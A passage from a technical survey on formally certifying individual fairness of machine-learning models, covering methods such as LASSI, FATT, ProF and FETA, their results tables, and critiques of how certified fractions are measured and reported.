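To find the direction for pale skin, they average the codes of photographs labelled as showing pale skin, average the codes of the others, and subtract. This gives a vector a. If z is the code of a photograph, its similar set is the line segment

z + t × a, for t between −ε and ε.

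Moving along the segment makes the skin in the decoded image gradually paler or darker. Two attributes require a disc instead of a segment, and each further attribute adds a dimension. An attribute with only a few sensible values, such as wearing a hat, needs no such set because a certifier can check each value separately.

Their system, LASSI, follows the same plan as the encoder method, but with a ball instead of a box and random sampling instead of a mixed-integer program. For each photograph, it takes these steps:

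1. It moves the code z by random amounts along a and passes the results through a second network, which produces the representations.
2. It finds a small ball that contains at least half of these representations and uses its centre as the photograph's representation. This technique, centre smoothing, also gives a distance d, and the centres for all similar photographs lie within d of this one.
3. It adds random noise to the centre many times, classifies each result, and takes the most frequent label. From how often that label wins, it computes a radius ρ within which the smoothed classifier's label can't change.
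4. It issues a certificate if d is smaller than ρ.

With two labels and noise of standard deviation σ, the radius is

ρ = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where p is a lower bound on the probability of the winning label and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If σ is 2.5 and p is 0.99, ρ is 5.8. If p is 0.90, ρ is only 3.2. A photograph with d = 4 would get a certificate in the first case but not in the second.

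LASSI estimates d and ρ from samples, so either can be wrong. Peychev and colleagues set the limits so that d has at most a 1% chance of being invalid, and ρ at most a 0.1% chance. Each certificate therefore holds with at least 98.9% confidence, and a test of 312 photographs should produce at most about three false certificates on average. The uncertainty comes only from the certifier's random draws, and a valid certificate still covers every point on the segment. More samples can lower the risk of an invalid certificate, but LASSI already draws more than 100,000 per photograph, which takes up to six seconds.

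The main experiments used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and classifiers that predict whether the person is smiling. Peychev and colleagues also tested whether a classifier gives the same label to the original photograph and to both ends of its segment. A classifier that fails this test on a photograph is treating it unfairly, so the share of photographs that pass is roughly an upper limit on the share treated fairly.

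| Attribute that varies | Certified, ordinary training | Certified, LASSI | Same label at the ends, ordinary | Same label at the ends, LASSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale skin | 0.6% | 98.0% | 78.4% | 99.6% |
| Youth | 38.2% | 98.8% | 95.3% | 99.6% |
| Blond hair | 3.4% | 94.7% | 83.3% | 99.2% |
| Heavy makeup | 0.4% | 91.3% | 75.8% | 97.9% |
| Pale skin, youth and blond hair | 0.0% | 86.5% | 77.9% | 96.9% |

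LASSI's accuracy was within a percentage point of the ordinary model's in every row. But the rise from 0.6% to 98.0% for pale skin overstates the gain in fairness. The ordinary model may treat up to 78.4% of the photographs fairly, though the certifier can prove this for only 0.6%. For LASSI, the proven share and the upper limit are close together, so we know much more precisely what share of photographs it treats fairly.

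The certified share depends heavily on the choice of the vector a. Peychev and colleagues also tried a direction perpendicular to the boundary of a linear classifier that detects pale skin, which may capture less of what correlates with pale skin in the photographs. The ordinary model's certified share rose from 0.6% to 34.0%, although the new vector was almost as long as the old one. A vector from a third method raised it to 89.0%. All three vectors are meant to represent a change in skin tone, so a certificate for "pale skin" means little without the vector and its length.

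A certificate also means little if Glow's images do not match reality. CelebA does not contain the same person with different skin tones, so Peychev and colleagues tested this on computer-generated pictures of simple shapes, for which they could produce every orientation. They certified 81.3% of 300 test pictures. The classifier's answer changed with the true orientation for 0.3% of the pictures, and none of these were certified. This is encouraging, but faces vary in far more ways than simple shapes. Peychev and colleagues acknowledge that a person may see two faces as similar when Glow's segment includes only one of them.

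### Words as regions of space

Text can't be changed by a small numerical amount, because replacing "he" with "she" swaps one whole word for another. Trying every combination of replacements quickly becomes impossible, since a 20-word sentence with nine alternatives for each word has 10²⁰ versions. But a language model first converts each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called its embedding, and a certifier can define a box around these numbers by setting a range for each one.

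In *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) do this for transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each of which updates the representation of every word using information from the other words. Before training the transformer, they train the embeddings on pairs of words. For a pair that should count as equivalent, such as "man" and "woman", the training penalty is proportional to the distance between the embeddings. An unrelated pair is penalized only if the distance is below a set margin. They then freeze the embeddings so that later training can't separate the gendered words again.

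For each sentence, the certifier searches for the largest radius at which it can prove that the label stays the same, even if every coordinate of every word moves by up to that radius at once. It then compares this radius with the largest distance between a gendered word and a word treated as its equivalent. If the radius is at least as large, the certificate covers every combination of these replacements. The proof uses zonotopes, which are like star sets whose only constraint is that each coefficient lies between −1 and 1. The method is sound and deterministic, but incomplete.

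Chen and colleagues rewrote the Adult records as sentences, with phrases such as "sex is female, marital status is Divorced", and tested 50 sentences for each model. They also trained a model to detect toxic comments and checked whether it still did so after toxic words were replaced with related ones.

| Task | Transformer blocks | Accuracy | Certified sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 8 | 88% | 90% |
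| Income | 10 | 88% | 12% |
| Toxic comments | 3 | 95% | 50% |

Adding two blocks reduced the certified share from 90% to 12% without changing accuracy. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether the larger model is less fair or only harder to verify. They describe the 50 sentences as held-out test data in one place and as a sample from the training set in another. If the sentences come from the training set, the certified shares may differ for new ones.

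These models are very small. Each embedding has eight numbers, while those in standard versions of BERT, a widely used 2018 language model, have at least several hundred. Chen and colleagues left BERT out because they considered it intractable to verify.

The result for income also depends heavily on the embeddings. After the special training, the equivalents of "male" and "female" are at most 0.0003 away in any coordinate, while the embeddings range from about −1.7 to 1.7. The model can hardly distinguish the two words, so the certificate is close to what deleting the word would achieve. Without this training, "male" and "female" were 0.76 apart and no sentence passed. Enumeration would also have been possible for these short records, because a sentence contains at most two gendered words, one for sex and one such as "husband", and trying 50 alternatives for each takes about 2,600 runs of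 a tiny model. The method has a clearer advantage for free text with many replaceable words.

As with photographs, someone has to decide which words count as equivalent. Chen and colleagues took their toxic vocabulary from a public list of bad words and treated each word's nearest neighbours in embedding space as its equivalents. One of the terms they examine is "gay". A certificate can correctly guarantee that the model will keep flagging a comment under such replacements, even if the model should never have flagged it.

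### Bounds from sampled prompts

Large language models usually write an answer instead of choosing a label, so a fairness check needs a way to compare two texts. In *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Parziale, Catolino and colleagues (2025) test for fairness, without proving it, by generating variants of a prompt and measuring how similar in meaning the answers are. Each test case specifies the purpose of the prompt, the conversation around it and a fairness threshold, which plays the same role as δ in epsilon-delta fairness.

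Sampling can still support a mathematical guarantee if the prompts are independent random draws from a fixed distribution. Suppose an auditor draws n pairs of prompts that differ only in the gender they mention, and the two answers agree in every pair. With 95% confidence, the share of all such pairs with different answers is then at most

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

or roughly 3/n. For 1,000 pairs, the limit is 0.3%. The auditor needs neither the model's weights nor any knowledge of its structure, so the calculation is the same for a model of any size.

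This bound is weaker than LASSI's certificates, although both depend on random samples. A LASSI certificate covers every image in one person's similar set, with a small risk from sampling that the certificate is false. The bound on prompts allows violations even when it is correct. If a million people send prompts from this distribution, up to 3,000 of them could get a different answer because of the gender they mention, and nobody would know which ones. The bound also doesn't apply if users write prompts unlike those in the distribution, or if someone searches for prompts that make the model fail.

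A fixed collection of test prompts does not give even this guarantee unless it is a random sample of the prompts that matter. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes about 2,500 pairs of prompts, selected from four public collections with the help of a language model. The researchers use the pairs to train and test models, not to certify them. Following rules they developed with experts, they label each pair by whether the demographic information affects what a correct answer must contain. The labels are necessary because the right answer to a medical question, for example, may depend on the patient's sex, and a rule that treats all gendered words as interchangeable would count that correct difference as unfair.

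Conformal methods provide another kind of statistical guarantee. They use example cases to choose a threshold so that, on average, a chosen share of new cases, such as 90%, will meet a requirement, provided the new cases come from the same source as the examples. *COFT* (2026) applies this idea to the step-by-step reasoning of language models. A conformal guarantee can't replace a certificate for an individual, because it can hold for nine users in ten and still fail for the same small group every time.

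## Training and repairing models so that more people can be certified

A better certifier can only detect fairness that a model already has. To certify people whom the model doesn't already treat fairly, a developer has to change the model or its decisions. The developer can change the training objective, the way training updates the weights, the weights of a finished model, or each decision as the model makes it.

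At ε = 0, deleting the protected attribute is a simple alternative to all these methods. It makes a model fair to everyone and can do so with little loss of accuracy. A method that aims only at ε = 0 is therefore useful only if it produces a more accurate model than deletion does or works where deletion is impossible, for example because nobody can retrain the model.

### Breeding fair trees

Ranzato and colleagues built a trainer called FATT, which uses a genetic algorithm to search for a good decision tree. It keeps a population of 32 trees and scores each by a weighted sum of its accuracy on the training data and the share of training cases at which the team's verifier, Silva, proves the tree fair. Trees with higher scores are more likely to become parents. FATT combines two parents by replacing a random subtree of one with a subtree of the other, and mutates trees by growing or pruning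 them. After a set number of rounds, it returns the best tree.

The table compares these trees with ordinary random forests under the NOISE-CAT relation. The results for FATT are medians over 1,000 runs because the algorithm is randomized.

| Dataset | Fair, forest and FATT | Accuracy, forest and FATT | Balanced accuracy, forest and FATT | Leaves in the FATT tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 77.50% and 95.21% | 82.76% and 80.84% | 70.29% and 61.86% | 43 |
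| COMPAS | 30.87% and 85.98% | 66.57% and 64.11% | 66.24% and 63.83% | 75 |
| Crime | 32.08% and 75.19% | 80.95% and 79.45% | 80.98% and 79.43% | 11 |
| German Credit | 90.00% and 99.50% | 76.50% and 72.00% | 63.62% and 52.54% | 2 |
| Health | 2.91% and 97.03% | 85.29% and 77.87% | 83.27% and 73.59% | 84 |
| Average | 46.67% and 90.58% | 78.41% and 74.85% | 72.88% and 66.25% | 43 |

Silva is exact for a single tree, so these trees are fairer and not just easier to verify. On average, their accuracy is 3.6 percentage points lower and their balanced accuracy is 6.6 points lower. The drop is largest on Health, where the protected attributes are age group and gender. Age helps predict ten-year survival, so a model that can't use it predicts less well.

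Deleting the protected categories would have produced part of the gain. Under CAT, where only those categories change, the FATT trees are fair to everyone in four of the test sets and to 99.99% of people in Health. NOISE-CAT is the union of NOISE and CAT, so a tree that passes CAT everywhere scores the same under NOISE-CAT as under NOISE. The only improvement that deletion doesn't explain is therefore the one under NOISE, where the average share of people treated fairly rose from 58.49% to 90.58%.

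The size of the trees explains some of this improvement. Each threshold in a tree can separate two similar people, and a small tree has few thresholds. To test this, Ranzato and colleagues trained trees with no fairness objective, but used the maximum depth and minimum number of cases per leaf from the best FATT trees. On average, these trees had 43 leaves instead of 572. They were fair to 70.0% of people under NOISE-CAT, compared with 52.3% for ordinary trees, and lost only 0.9 points of accuracy. Limiting the size gave almost half of FATT's gain over ordinary trees. On COMPAS, however, the resulting tree was identical to the ordinary one in size, accuracy and fairness, and was fair to only 22.25% of people.

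FATT doesn't guarantee in advance that a new applicant will pass the fairness check. But Silva verifies FATT's small trees almost instantly, so a bank could run the check with every decision.

### A fairness penalty for neural networks

Developers train a neural network by reducing its loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the recorded labels. The gradient describes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Each training step moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Khedr and Shoukry add a fairness penalty and minimise

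(1 − λ) × loss + λ × penalty,

where λ determines how much fairness counts.

They tried two penalties. For each person in the training data, the local penalty bounds the worst loss that anyone similar could have, assuming that the person's recorded label is right for everyone similar. The global penalty uses the product network, which contains two copies of the original network, to bound the largest difference between the outputs for two inputs.

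The global penalty should apply only to pairs of similar inputs, but the bound that Khedr and Shoukry derive covers every pair in the domain. If a bank's network gives approval probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9, the penalty is at least 0.8 even if sex has no effect on them. The training therefore pushes all outputs closer together, even for dissimilar people. Khedr and Shoukry prove that a network with zero penalty is fair, but such a network gives everyone the same output. The useful guarantee comes from running their verifier after training, which they also do.

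The next table gives the share of partitions of the input space without a counterexample when only the protected attribute may change.

| Dataset | Certified: ordinary, local penalty, global penalty | Accuracy: ordinary, local penalty, global penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1.77%, 95.31%, 97.86% | 84.55%, 83.25%, 82.33% |
| COMPAS | 47.22%, 100%, 100% | 68.30%, 63.82%, 65.08% |
| German Credit | 14.81%, 82.71%, 92.59% | 75.30%, 69.66%, 72.66% |
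| Law School | 34.16%, 86.45%, 70.10% | 87.60%, 86.69%, 84.90% |

Neither penalty is always better. The accuracies may be slightly too high because Khedr and Shoukry chose the settings that gave the best accuracy on the test data. Deleting the attribute would also have certified every partition here, so the penalties are more interesting when numerical features may differ too.

In that setting, Khedr and Shoukry varied the penalty weight λ on German Credit. Raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 increased the share of certified partitions from 8.64% to 95.06% and lowered accuracy from 74.33% to 73.00%. At 0.05, every partition was certified, but accuracy fell to 66.33%, which is lower than the roughly 70% a model would get by always predicting the most common label. On Law School, the global penalty raised the certified share from 6.87% to only 51.87%, and accuracy fell by almost eight percentage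 points.

### Starting fair and staying fair

Penalties make fairness more likely, but someone still has to verify the trained model. In *Correct-By-Construction*, Zhang and Sun (2025) try to make verification after training unnecessary by starting from a network that a verifier has proved globally fair at ε = 0, then training it with updates that are supposed to preserve fairness.

A fair starting network is easy to find. Zhang and Sun suggest setting every weight to a tiny positive or negative number chosen at random, such as ±e⁻¹⁰ (about ±0.00005). Fairify, which had certified none of 25 trained networks, proved all six of their starting networks fair in 2 to 38 minutes each. These networks seem to give everyone the same label. Their accuracies on Adult, COMPAS and Health (75.4%, 55.6% and 68.0%) exactly match the shares of the most common label in the test sets that Ranzato and colleagues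 used.

The updates use randomised response, a technique from surveys on sensitive topics in which people sometimes give a random answer instead of the true one. In each training step, the program keeps a person's real protected value with probability

p = e^γ / (e^γ + k − 1),

where k is the number of possible values. Otherwise it substitutes one of the other values at random. With two sexes and γ = 0, p is one half, so the sex that the network receives is pure noise.

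The central theorem gives two conditions under which a network "is expected to be individually fair" after a single update. First, the network must give equal outputs for all protected values before the update. The second condition applies to every neuron whose value doesn't depend on the protected attribute although at least one of its inputs does. For the parameters at that neuron's depth and in all earlier layers, the gradient must average to zero over the randomised attribute, whatever the person's other features are. Zhang and Sun choose γ before training by solving the equations that the gradient condition gives.

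From this they conclude that training a fair network with their algorithm is "guaranteed" to produce another fair network. That doesn't follow, because an update that is zero on average need not be zero in any particular step. Suppose a bank computes

score = v × income + w × s,

where s is −1 for women and 1 for men, and v and w both start at 0. The gradient of the score with respect to w is s, which averages to zero only if γ = 0. Zhang and Sun train on batches of 64 people. In the first batch, each person pushes w up or down by the same amount, and the direction is random. The pushes cancel exactly only if 32 go each way, which has a probability of about 10%. In the other 90% of cases w is no longer zero, and applicants whose score is close enough to zero get different decisions depending on their sex. If w is equally likely to become 0.01 or −0.01, it is zero on average, but both possible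 networks are unfair.

Zhang and Sun address this with Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the probability of a large deviation from the average. A larger sample makes such a deviation less likely, but small deviations remain. After the first small deviation, the network no longer meets the theorem's assumption of equal outputs, so the theorem doesn't apply to the next step.

The argument has other gaps:

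- The proof uses a linear approximation that is exact only for infinitely small steps, while the experiments use a learning rate of 0.01.
- Fairify proves that the starting network gives equal labels, but the proof needs equal scores. A network can give women and men slightly different scores that are always on the same side of zero.
- A single γ has to satisfy an equation for each of many parameters and for every input, and the gradients in these equations change during training.

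The method may still work well in practice. When the attribute is pure noise, it doesn't help the model predict, so its influence should stay small during training. Zhang and Sun changed the protected attribute of every person in the test data, and no prediction changed in any of nine combinations of dataset and attribute. With ordinary training, the share of people whose prediction stayed the same ranged from 25.6% on Law School to 96.8% on Adult. The method reduced average accuracy only from 80.8% to 80.2%, though accuracy on COMPAS fell by almost five points. Training on Adult took 2% longer than usual, while Ruoss and colleagues' encoder training took about four times as long.

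These tests are good evidence for people like those in the data. The Adult test set has 6,512 people, and finding no violation among them implies, with 95% confidence, that a network treats at most about 0.05% of such people unfairly. But Zhang and Sun claim fairness for the whole input space without having run a verifier on the trained networks. Deleting the attribute guarantees this fairness without these assumptions.

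### Repairing a trained network

ProF, the repair method of Ma and colleagues, is meant for users who have only a small part of the training data, such as a company that bought its network from someone else. It changes the trained network's weights until the network is provably fair to each of the 100 people in a repair set. Another 500 training records, or 100 for German Credit, help preserve accuracy.

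ProF begins with the hidden layers. For each person in the repair set, it bounds the values that the neurons in the last hidden layer can take anywhere in that person's similar set. It then adjusts the weights for 200 steps to narrow these intervals while keeping the ordinary loss low. If every interval shrank to a single point, the output layer would receive the same input for everyone in the similar set and would give them all the same label. The intervals usually keep some width, so this step alone does not guarantee equal labels.

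The guarantee comes from changing the last layer's weights and bias. A mixed-integer program minimizes the total change while requiring that, for each person in the repair set, either the lowest possible score in the similar set is at least zero or the highest is below zero. A 0-or-1 variable for each person records which condition holds.

The small network from the section on local certification shows why tight bounds matter for repair. Its score is 1 − 0.1 × (h₁ + h₂), and it is unfair because the score can fall to −0.6. If both output weights are changed to −a, the score cannot fall below zero as long as a times the maximum of h₁ + h₂ is at most 1. This maximum is 28 according to interval bounds, so ProF would have to change the weights from −0.1 to −0.036. With linear bounds it is 19.6, and weights of −0.051 are enough. The true maximum is 16, which would allow −0.0625. Looser bounds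 therefore require larger weight changes, which Ma and colleagues found also lower accuracy.

Linear bounds are difficult to use here because the score multiplies the new weights by the neurons' values, and both are unknown. With the weights fixed, finding the lowest score is a linear program. Any feasible solution to its dual, a second linear program, gives a valid lower bound on that score. The new weights appear in the dual only in linear constraints, so the solver can choose the weights and prove the bound at the same time.

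Ma and colleagues prove that any solution to this program makes the repaired network fair to everyone in the repair set, in that each person gets the same label as all similar inputs. A solution always exists, since setting all the last layer's weights to zero gives everybody the same label. Minimising the change discourages this but doesn't rule it out. The proof also doesn't guarantee which label people get, so a repair may turn an approval into a refusal for a whole set of similar inputs.

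For everyone else, the program has no constraints and the theorem gives no guarantee. Ma and colleagues therefore measured how often the repaired networks were unfair to other people. The table gives averages over nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute at ε = 0. The random inputs are 100,000 points from the whole input space.

| Method | Unfair in the repair set | Unfair in the whole dataset | Unfair among random inputs | Change in accuracy | Time |
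|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 9.22% | 10.56% | 4.79% | – | – |
| Flipping | 3.56% | 4.13% | 1.90% | −1.81 points | about 1 s |
| CARE | 3.33% | 4.54% | 3.49% | −2.37 points | 244 s |
| GRFT | 2.78% | 3.02% | 1.31% | −3.32 points | about 1 s |
| ProF | 0% | 0.43% | 0.33% | −2.27 points | 18 s |

Flipping trains the network further on copies of the records with the protected attribute changed and the label kept the same. CARE uses a causal model to find the neurons responsible for the unfairness, then searches for better weights for them. GRFT directly reduces the difference between the network's outputs for pairs of people it treats differently. All three work with individual pairs and can miss other members of a set of similar people, whereas ProF computes bounds that cover the whole set.

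The theorem guarantees the zero in the first column. Ma and colleagues report improvements of 95.93% for the whole dataset (from 10.56% to 0.43%) and 93.16% for the input space (from 4.79% to 0.33%). For each record in the dataset, they tried every value of the protected attribute, which proves whether the network is fair to that person. But they could know the result only after the repair, and it doesn't extend to new applicants. The input-space figures are statistical estimates from random inputs.

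Much of ProF's average improvement comes from age in COMPAS, where the original network was unfair to 44.86% of people and the repaired one to 0.49%. For race in Adult, GRFT did better than ProF, leaving 0.64% of the dataset unfairly treated compared with 1.48%. On German Credit, ProF removed all the unfairness it could measure, but accuracy fell from 72.67% to 69.67%, about what a network would get by classifying every customer as a good risk.

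Ma and colleagues also allowed one unprotected feature to vary slightly, for example working hours by up to one hour a week in Adult. ProF again eliminated unfairness in the repair set and reduced it by about 92% outside it. For these infinite similar sets, they searched for violations outside the repair set by sampling, so the remaining unfairness may be higher than they measured. In this setting, flipping left slightly more people in the repair set unfairly treated than before.

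Four testing tools that search specifically for unfair inputs still found violations in the networks repaired with ProF, between 5% and 16% as many as in the originals. A company could put more people in the repair set, but each one adds a 0-or-1 variable, and the solver's running time can grow exponentially with the number of these variables. That number doesn't depend on the size of the network.

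In *Efficient Counterexample-Guided Fairness Verification and Repair of Neural Networks*, Fayyazi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) guide the repair with counterexamples instead of a fixed set of people. Their framework, FaVeR, repeatedly finds the most sensitive neurons and adjusts their weights.

### Correcting each decision

Another approach is to leave the network unfair and correct its decisions. *FETA* (Mohammadi, Sivaraman and Farnadi, 2022) does this with a majority vote. For each person, it tries every combination of the protected attributes, keeps the rest of the record fixed, and returns the label that the network gives most often. With two sexes and five races, each loan applicant has ten versions. If the network approves seven of them, the bank makes the loan, whichever version is real.

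The corrected classifier is globally fair at ε = 0. Two people who differ only in protected attributes have the same list of versions, so the vote gives them the same result. This guarantee holds for any network, and the correction needs no retraining or training data.

Mohammadi and colleagues define the vote so that a tie counts as the positive label, which preserves the guarantee. But the algorithm they print reverses the network's decision whenever at least half of the versions have the opposite label. If sex is the only protected attribute, and the network approves a man but refuses a woman with the same finances, each of them has one opposite version out of two. The printed algorithm therefore refuses the man and approves the woman, which reverses the discrimination instead of removing it. Returning the same fixed label in every tie solves the problem. With a single two-valued protected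 attribute, every disagreement is a tie, so the choice of label determines the outcome for everyone the network treats unfairly.

In a newer Adult dataset, Mohammadi and colleagues protect age, marital status, race, native country and sex, which gives 74 × 7 × 5 × 41 × 2 = 212,380 versions of each person. They encode the network as a mixed-integer program and use a solver to collect versions with the opposite label, stopping when it has found half of the total. In their comparison, this took 9.2 seconds per person, while trying every version took 71.5 seconds. But the network has only three hidden layers of 16 neurons, so running all the versions takes fewer than 500 million multiplications. An ordinary computer can do that in about a second if it processes the versions together, so the solver may be unnecessary for networks this small.

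The vote alone can substantially reduce accuracy, so Mohammadi and colleagues also retrain the network when they can. For each person in a sample of the training data, a solver finds the version whose score differs most from the original. The program adds this version to the training batch with the person's recorded label. Retraining alone doesn't guarantee fairness, but it leaves fewer decisions for the vote to change.

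| Dataset | Network alone | With the vote | With retraining and the vote | Without protected attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 76.70% | 74.20% | 75.30% | 70.30% |
| New Adult | 81.57% | 73.23% | 79.46% | 78.90% |
| Law School | 82.72% | 74.36% | 84.14% | 74.19% |

The vote alone lowers accuracy by up to 8.4 points, but with retraining as well, the largest loss is 2.1 points, and accuracy on Law School rises. On the new Adult data, retraining also reduced the share of people with a counterexample from 89.4% to 15.3% and the average decision time from about 120 seconds to 10.

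The comparison in the last column, where the vote does much better than deletion, gives FETA an advantage because its networks had been fully trained before the retraining began. Mohammadi and colleagues trained the model without protected attributes only for the same 50 rounds, and on the same fraction of the data, as they used for retraining (1% for the new Adult data and 2% for Law School). On Law School, this model is barely more accurate than always giving the most common label, which scores 72.98%, and this suggests that it had not finished learning. A fully trained model might close much of the gap and would give the same guarantee without a vote, so the vote is most useful for a network that nobody can retrain.

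The vote also works only at ε = 0, where people with identical unprotected features form a group separate from everyone else, and each group can have its own result. When ε is positive, the groups overlap and form the chains of similar people that make global fairness so strict. Correcting the labels until all similar people agreed would then give everyone in a chain the same decision.

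## What makes the certified fraction high or low

The certified fraction is the share of test points at which a certifier proves that the model is fair. It depends on the model, but also on the certifier, the time limit, the choice of test points and how strictly fairness is defined.

Suppose a sound certifier examines 200 loan applicants. It certifies 150, finds counterexamples for 20 and returns "unknown" for the other 30. The model is then fair to at least 150 of them, or 75%. A counterexample proves unfairness, so the model is fair to at most 180, or 90%. In general, for n test points with c certificates and v violations,

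c/n ≤ fair share ≤ 1 − v/n.

The gap between the two bounds is the share of "unknown" verdicts. The certified fraction can therefore fall either because the model treats fewer people fairly or because the certifier returns "unknown" for more of the people the model treats fairly.

A high certified fraction leaves little uncertainty about the true share of inputs that are treated fairly. In one test of a nearest-neighbour classifier on COMPAS, Li and colleagues certified 95% of the inputs, so the true share was between 95% and 100%. In one of their tests on Adult, they certified 43.6%, and the true share could be anywhere from there to 100%, because their certifier doesn't search for violations. A tester could get an upper bound with little computation by switching the protected attribute in each record and rerunning the classifier, since every changed label would be a violation.

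The running bounds that Zhao and colleagues compute for tree ensembles have a similar form, but they measure volume, meaning how much of the input space a set of inputs fills. Let T be the volume of the whole space and L the volume that the tool has so far excluded because the model's confidence there is low. Let C be the volume of the confident inputs it has finished checking, and U the unfair part of C. Then

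(C − U)/(T − L) ≤ fair share ≤ (T − L − U)/(T − L).

If T is 100, L is 20, C is 60 and U is 6, the fair share lies between 67.5% and 92.5%. The 25-point gap is the 20 unchecked units divided by 80. Checking more volume narrows the gap, so the tool starts with the largest boxes.

### Shares of people, volume and partitions

Papers use different denominators for the certified fraction. Li et al., Ranzato et al. and Tumlin et al. count test points. Kim et al. and Zhao et al. measure the volume of the input space. Biswas and Rajan, and Khedr and Shoukry, divide the input space into partitions and count those without a counterexample.

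One model can have very different scores on these scales. Suppose incomes range from 0 to 100,000 dollars, and a bank's model is unfair only to people who earn between 44,000 and 46,000, and to all of them. By volume, the model is 98% fair. If an auditor divides the range into two equal partitions, one contains unfair cases, so the score is 50%. With ten partitions the score is 90%, and with a hundred it is 98%. The share of test points treated fairly depends on the applicants' incomes. If a quarter of them earn between 44,000 and 46,000, that share is 75%.

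The same thing happens with real networks. Kim and colleagues ran both FairQuant and Fairify, Biswas and Rajan's tool, on a German Credit network with nine hidden neurons. Fairify divided the input space into 201 partitions, certified six, found a counterexample in 194 and left one undecided, so at most 3.5% of the partitions are fair. FairQuant proved the same network fair on at least 58.44% of the input space by volume.

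Counterexamples also give a useful upper bound on the certified fraction when it is measured over test points, but almost none when it is measured by volume. In this network, Fairify's 194 counterexamples are a negligible part of an input space with more than 435 trillion possible people.

The share of test points that pass can differ just as much from the share of input volume certified. For Adult networks with a single hidden layer of 50 neurons, *NNV3* reports that 87% of the sampled people passed when only the sensitive attribute changed, while FairQuant certified 33.29% of the volume. These are probably two different networks, since the accuracies reported for this design differ slightly. FairQuant left the remaining 66.7% undecided rather than proving it unfair. But even for one network and a perfect certifier, the two shares would agree only if real people were spread evenly over the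 input space. Borca-Tasciuc, Guo and colleagues (2023) distinguish plain volume from volume weighted by probability, and the weighted volume is closer to a share of people.

### Epsilon and the margin

The fair share of a sample can't rise as ε grows. *NNV3* shows how quickly the certified share fell for two networks trained on Adult:

| ε | Hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons | One hidden layer of 50 neurons |
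|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 87% |
| 0.01 | 87% | 86% |
| 0.02 | 84% | 84% |
| 0.03 | 81% | 82% |
| 0.05 | 69% | 71% |
| 0.07 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.10 | 22% | 27% |

Each person has a largest ε at which the prediction is still fair, and the table shows how these limits are distributed, provided the sample stayed the same. For the smaller network, 8% of people have a limit between 0 and 0.03, 19% between 0.05 and 0.07, and 28% between 0.07 and 0.10. Reporting only the result at ε = 0.02 would therefore give a very different impression of the network than reporting only the result at ε = 0.10.

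A person's limit depends on the margin. For a model that computes a weighted sum, the worst case lowers an approved applicant's score by

g + ε × (|w₁| + … + |wₘ|),

where w₁ to wₘ are the weights of the numerical features and g is the most that a change in the protected attributes can take away. In the rescaled bank example, this is 0.3 + 3ε for a man. Take ten approved men with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. At ε = 0, eight of them have a large enough margin. At ε = 0.1 five do, and at ε = 0.2 only two. The share falls quickly when many people are close to the boundary, or when many numerical features with large weights can move at once.

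### Network size

The certified fraction falls at almost the same rate for the two Adult networks. *NNV3* describes the smaller network's decline as steeper, but the largest difference between the two, 22% against 27%, could easily be due to chance in samples of about 100 people.

Kim and colleagues' seven COMPAS networks are better evidence on the effect of network size, because FairQuant left nothing undecided for them and so its certified fractions are exact. The fractions all lie between 97.3% and 98.2%, with no clear trend from the smallest network to the largest.

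Networks of equal size can have very different certified fractions. On the Adult dataset, two networks with 24 hidden neurons each had certified fractions of 90.68% and 58.82%. Size seems to matter mostly because larger networks are harder to verify, which may also explain why the certified fraction fell sharply when Chen and colleagues enlarged their income classifier.

### Does the FairNNV score measure fairness or accuracy?

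The percentages in *NNV3* come from FairNNV, whose developers call the certified fraction the Verified Fairness score. Inputs the tool can't decide count as not fair. Tumlin and colleagues tested each of nine networks on 100 people at ε = 0. The protected attribute was age for Bank Marketing and gender for the other two datasets.

| Dataset | Neurons | Accuracy | Verified Fairness score |
|---|---|---|---|
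| Adult | 26 | 84.69% | 89% |
| Adult | 52 | 84.77% | 87% |
| Adult | 202 | 84.53% | 88% |
| German Credit | 52 | 76.00% | 74% |
| German Credit | 102 | 74.66% | 77% |
| German Credit | 11 | 74.00% | 74% |
| Bank Marketing | 34 | 88.99% | 89% |
| Bank Marketing | 20 | 88.83% | 85% |
| Bank Marketing | 130 | 88.69% | 84% |

The score is within five percentage points of the accuracy in every row. If the two were the same quantity, chance would produce differences of about this size in samples of 100. There is no reason for them to be the same, since a network that ignored the protected attribute would score 100% here however many mistakes it made.

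The code in VeriVITAL's tutorial for the tool suggests an explanation. It checks whether the network gives everyone in the similar set the person's recorded label, so anyone the network misclassifies fails, even if the network treats all similar people alike. But according to Tumlin and colleagues and VeriVITAL's theory page, the tool compares outputs with the network's original prediction, so it is unclear which version produced the published scores.

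If the published scores came from the tutorial's version, most of the missing 11% to 13% on Adult would be ordinary errors rather than unfair decisions. This would fit Zhang and Sun's finding that 96.8% of predictions stayed unchanged after ordinary training on Adult, though they used a different network. Running the nine networks on the original and altered records would settle the question in seconds.

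The tutorial's version still gives a valid lower bound on the share of people treated fairly, because the set it checks includes each person's own record, but the bound is lower than it needs to be.

The tutorial's rounded results also raise doubts. For the Adult network with 50 hidden neurons, the tutorial reports about 65% at ε = 0.02, while *NNV3* reports 84%. For one German Credit network, the tutorial's score rises from 77% at ε = 0 to about 80% at ε = 0.02. The true share of people treated fairly can't rise with ε if the sample stays the same, so the 77% and 80% figures probably come from different samples.

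### Stricter requirements and other attributes

Li and colleagues measured how the certified share falls as they add requirements. Every column of percentages in the table allows for some wrong training labels. The second also allows for changes in the protected attribute, and the third adds changes in numerical features of up to 1% of their range.

| Dataset and attribute | Wrong labels allowed | Labels only | Attribute may change | Numerical features may vary too |
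|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary, gender | 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Student, gender | 1 | 60.0% | 44.6% | 32.3% |
| German Credit, gender | 10 | 48.0% | 44.0% | 43.0% |
| COMPAS, race | 10 | 95.0% | 62.4% | 56.4% |
| COMPAS, gender | 10 | 95.0% | 65.3% | 59.4% |
| Default Credit, gender | 50 | 83.2% | 73.3% | 64.4% |
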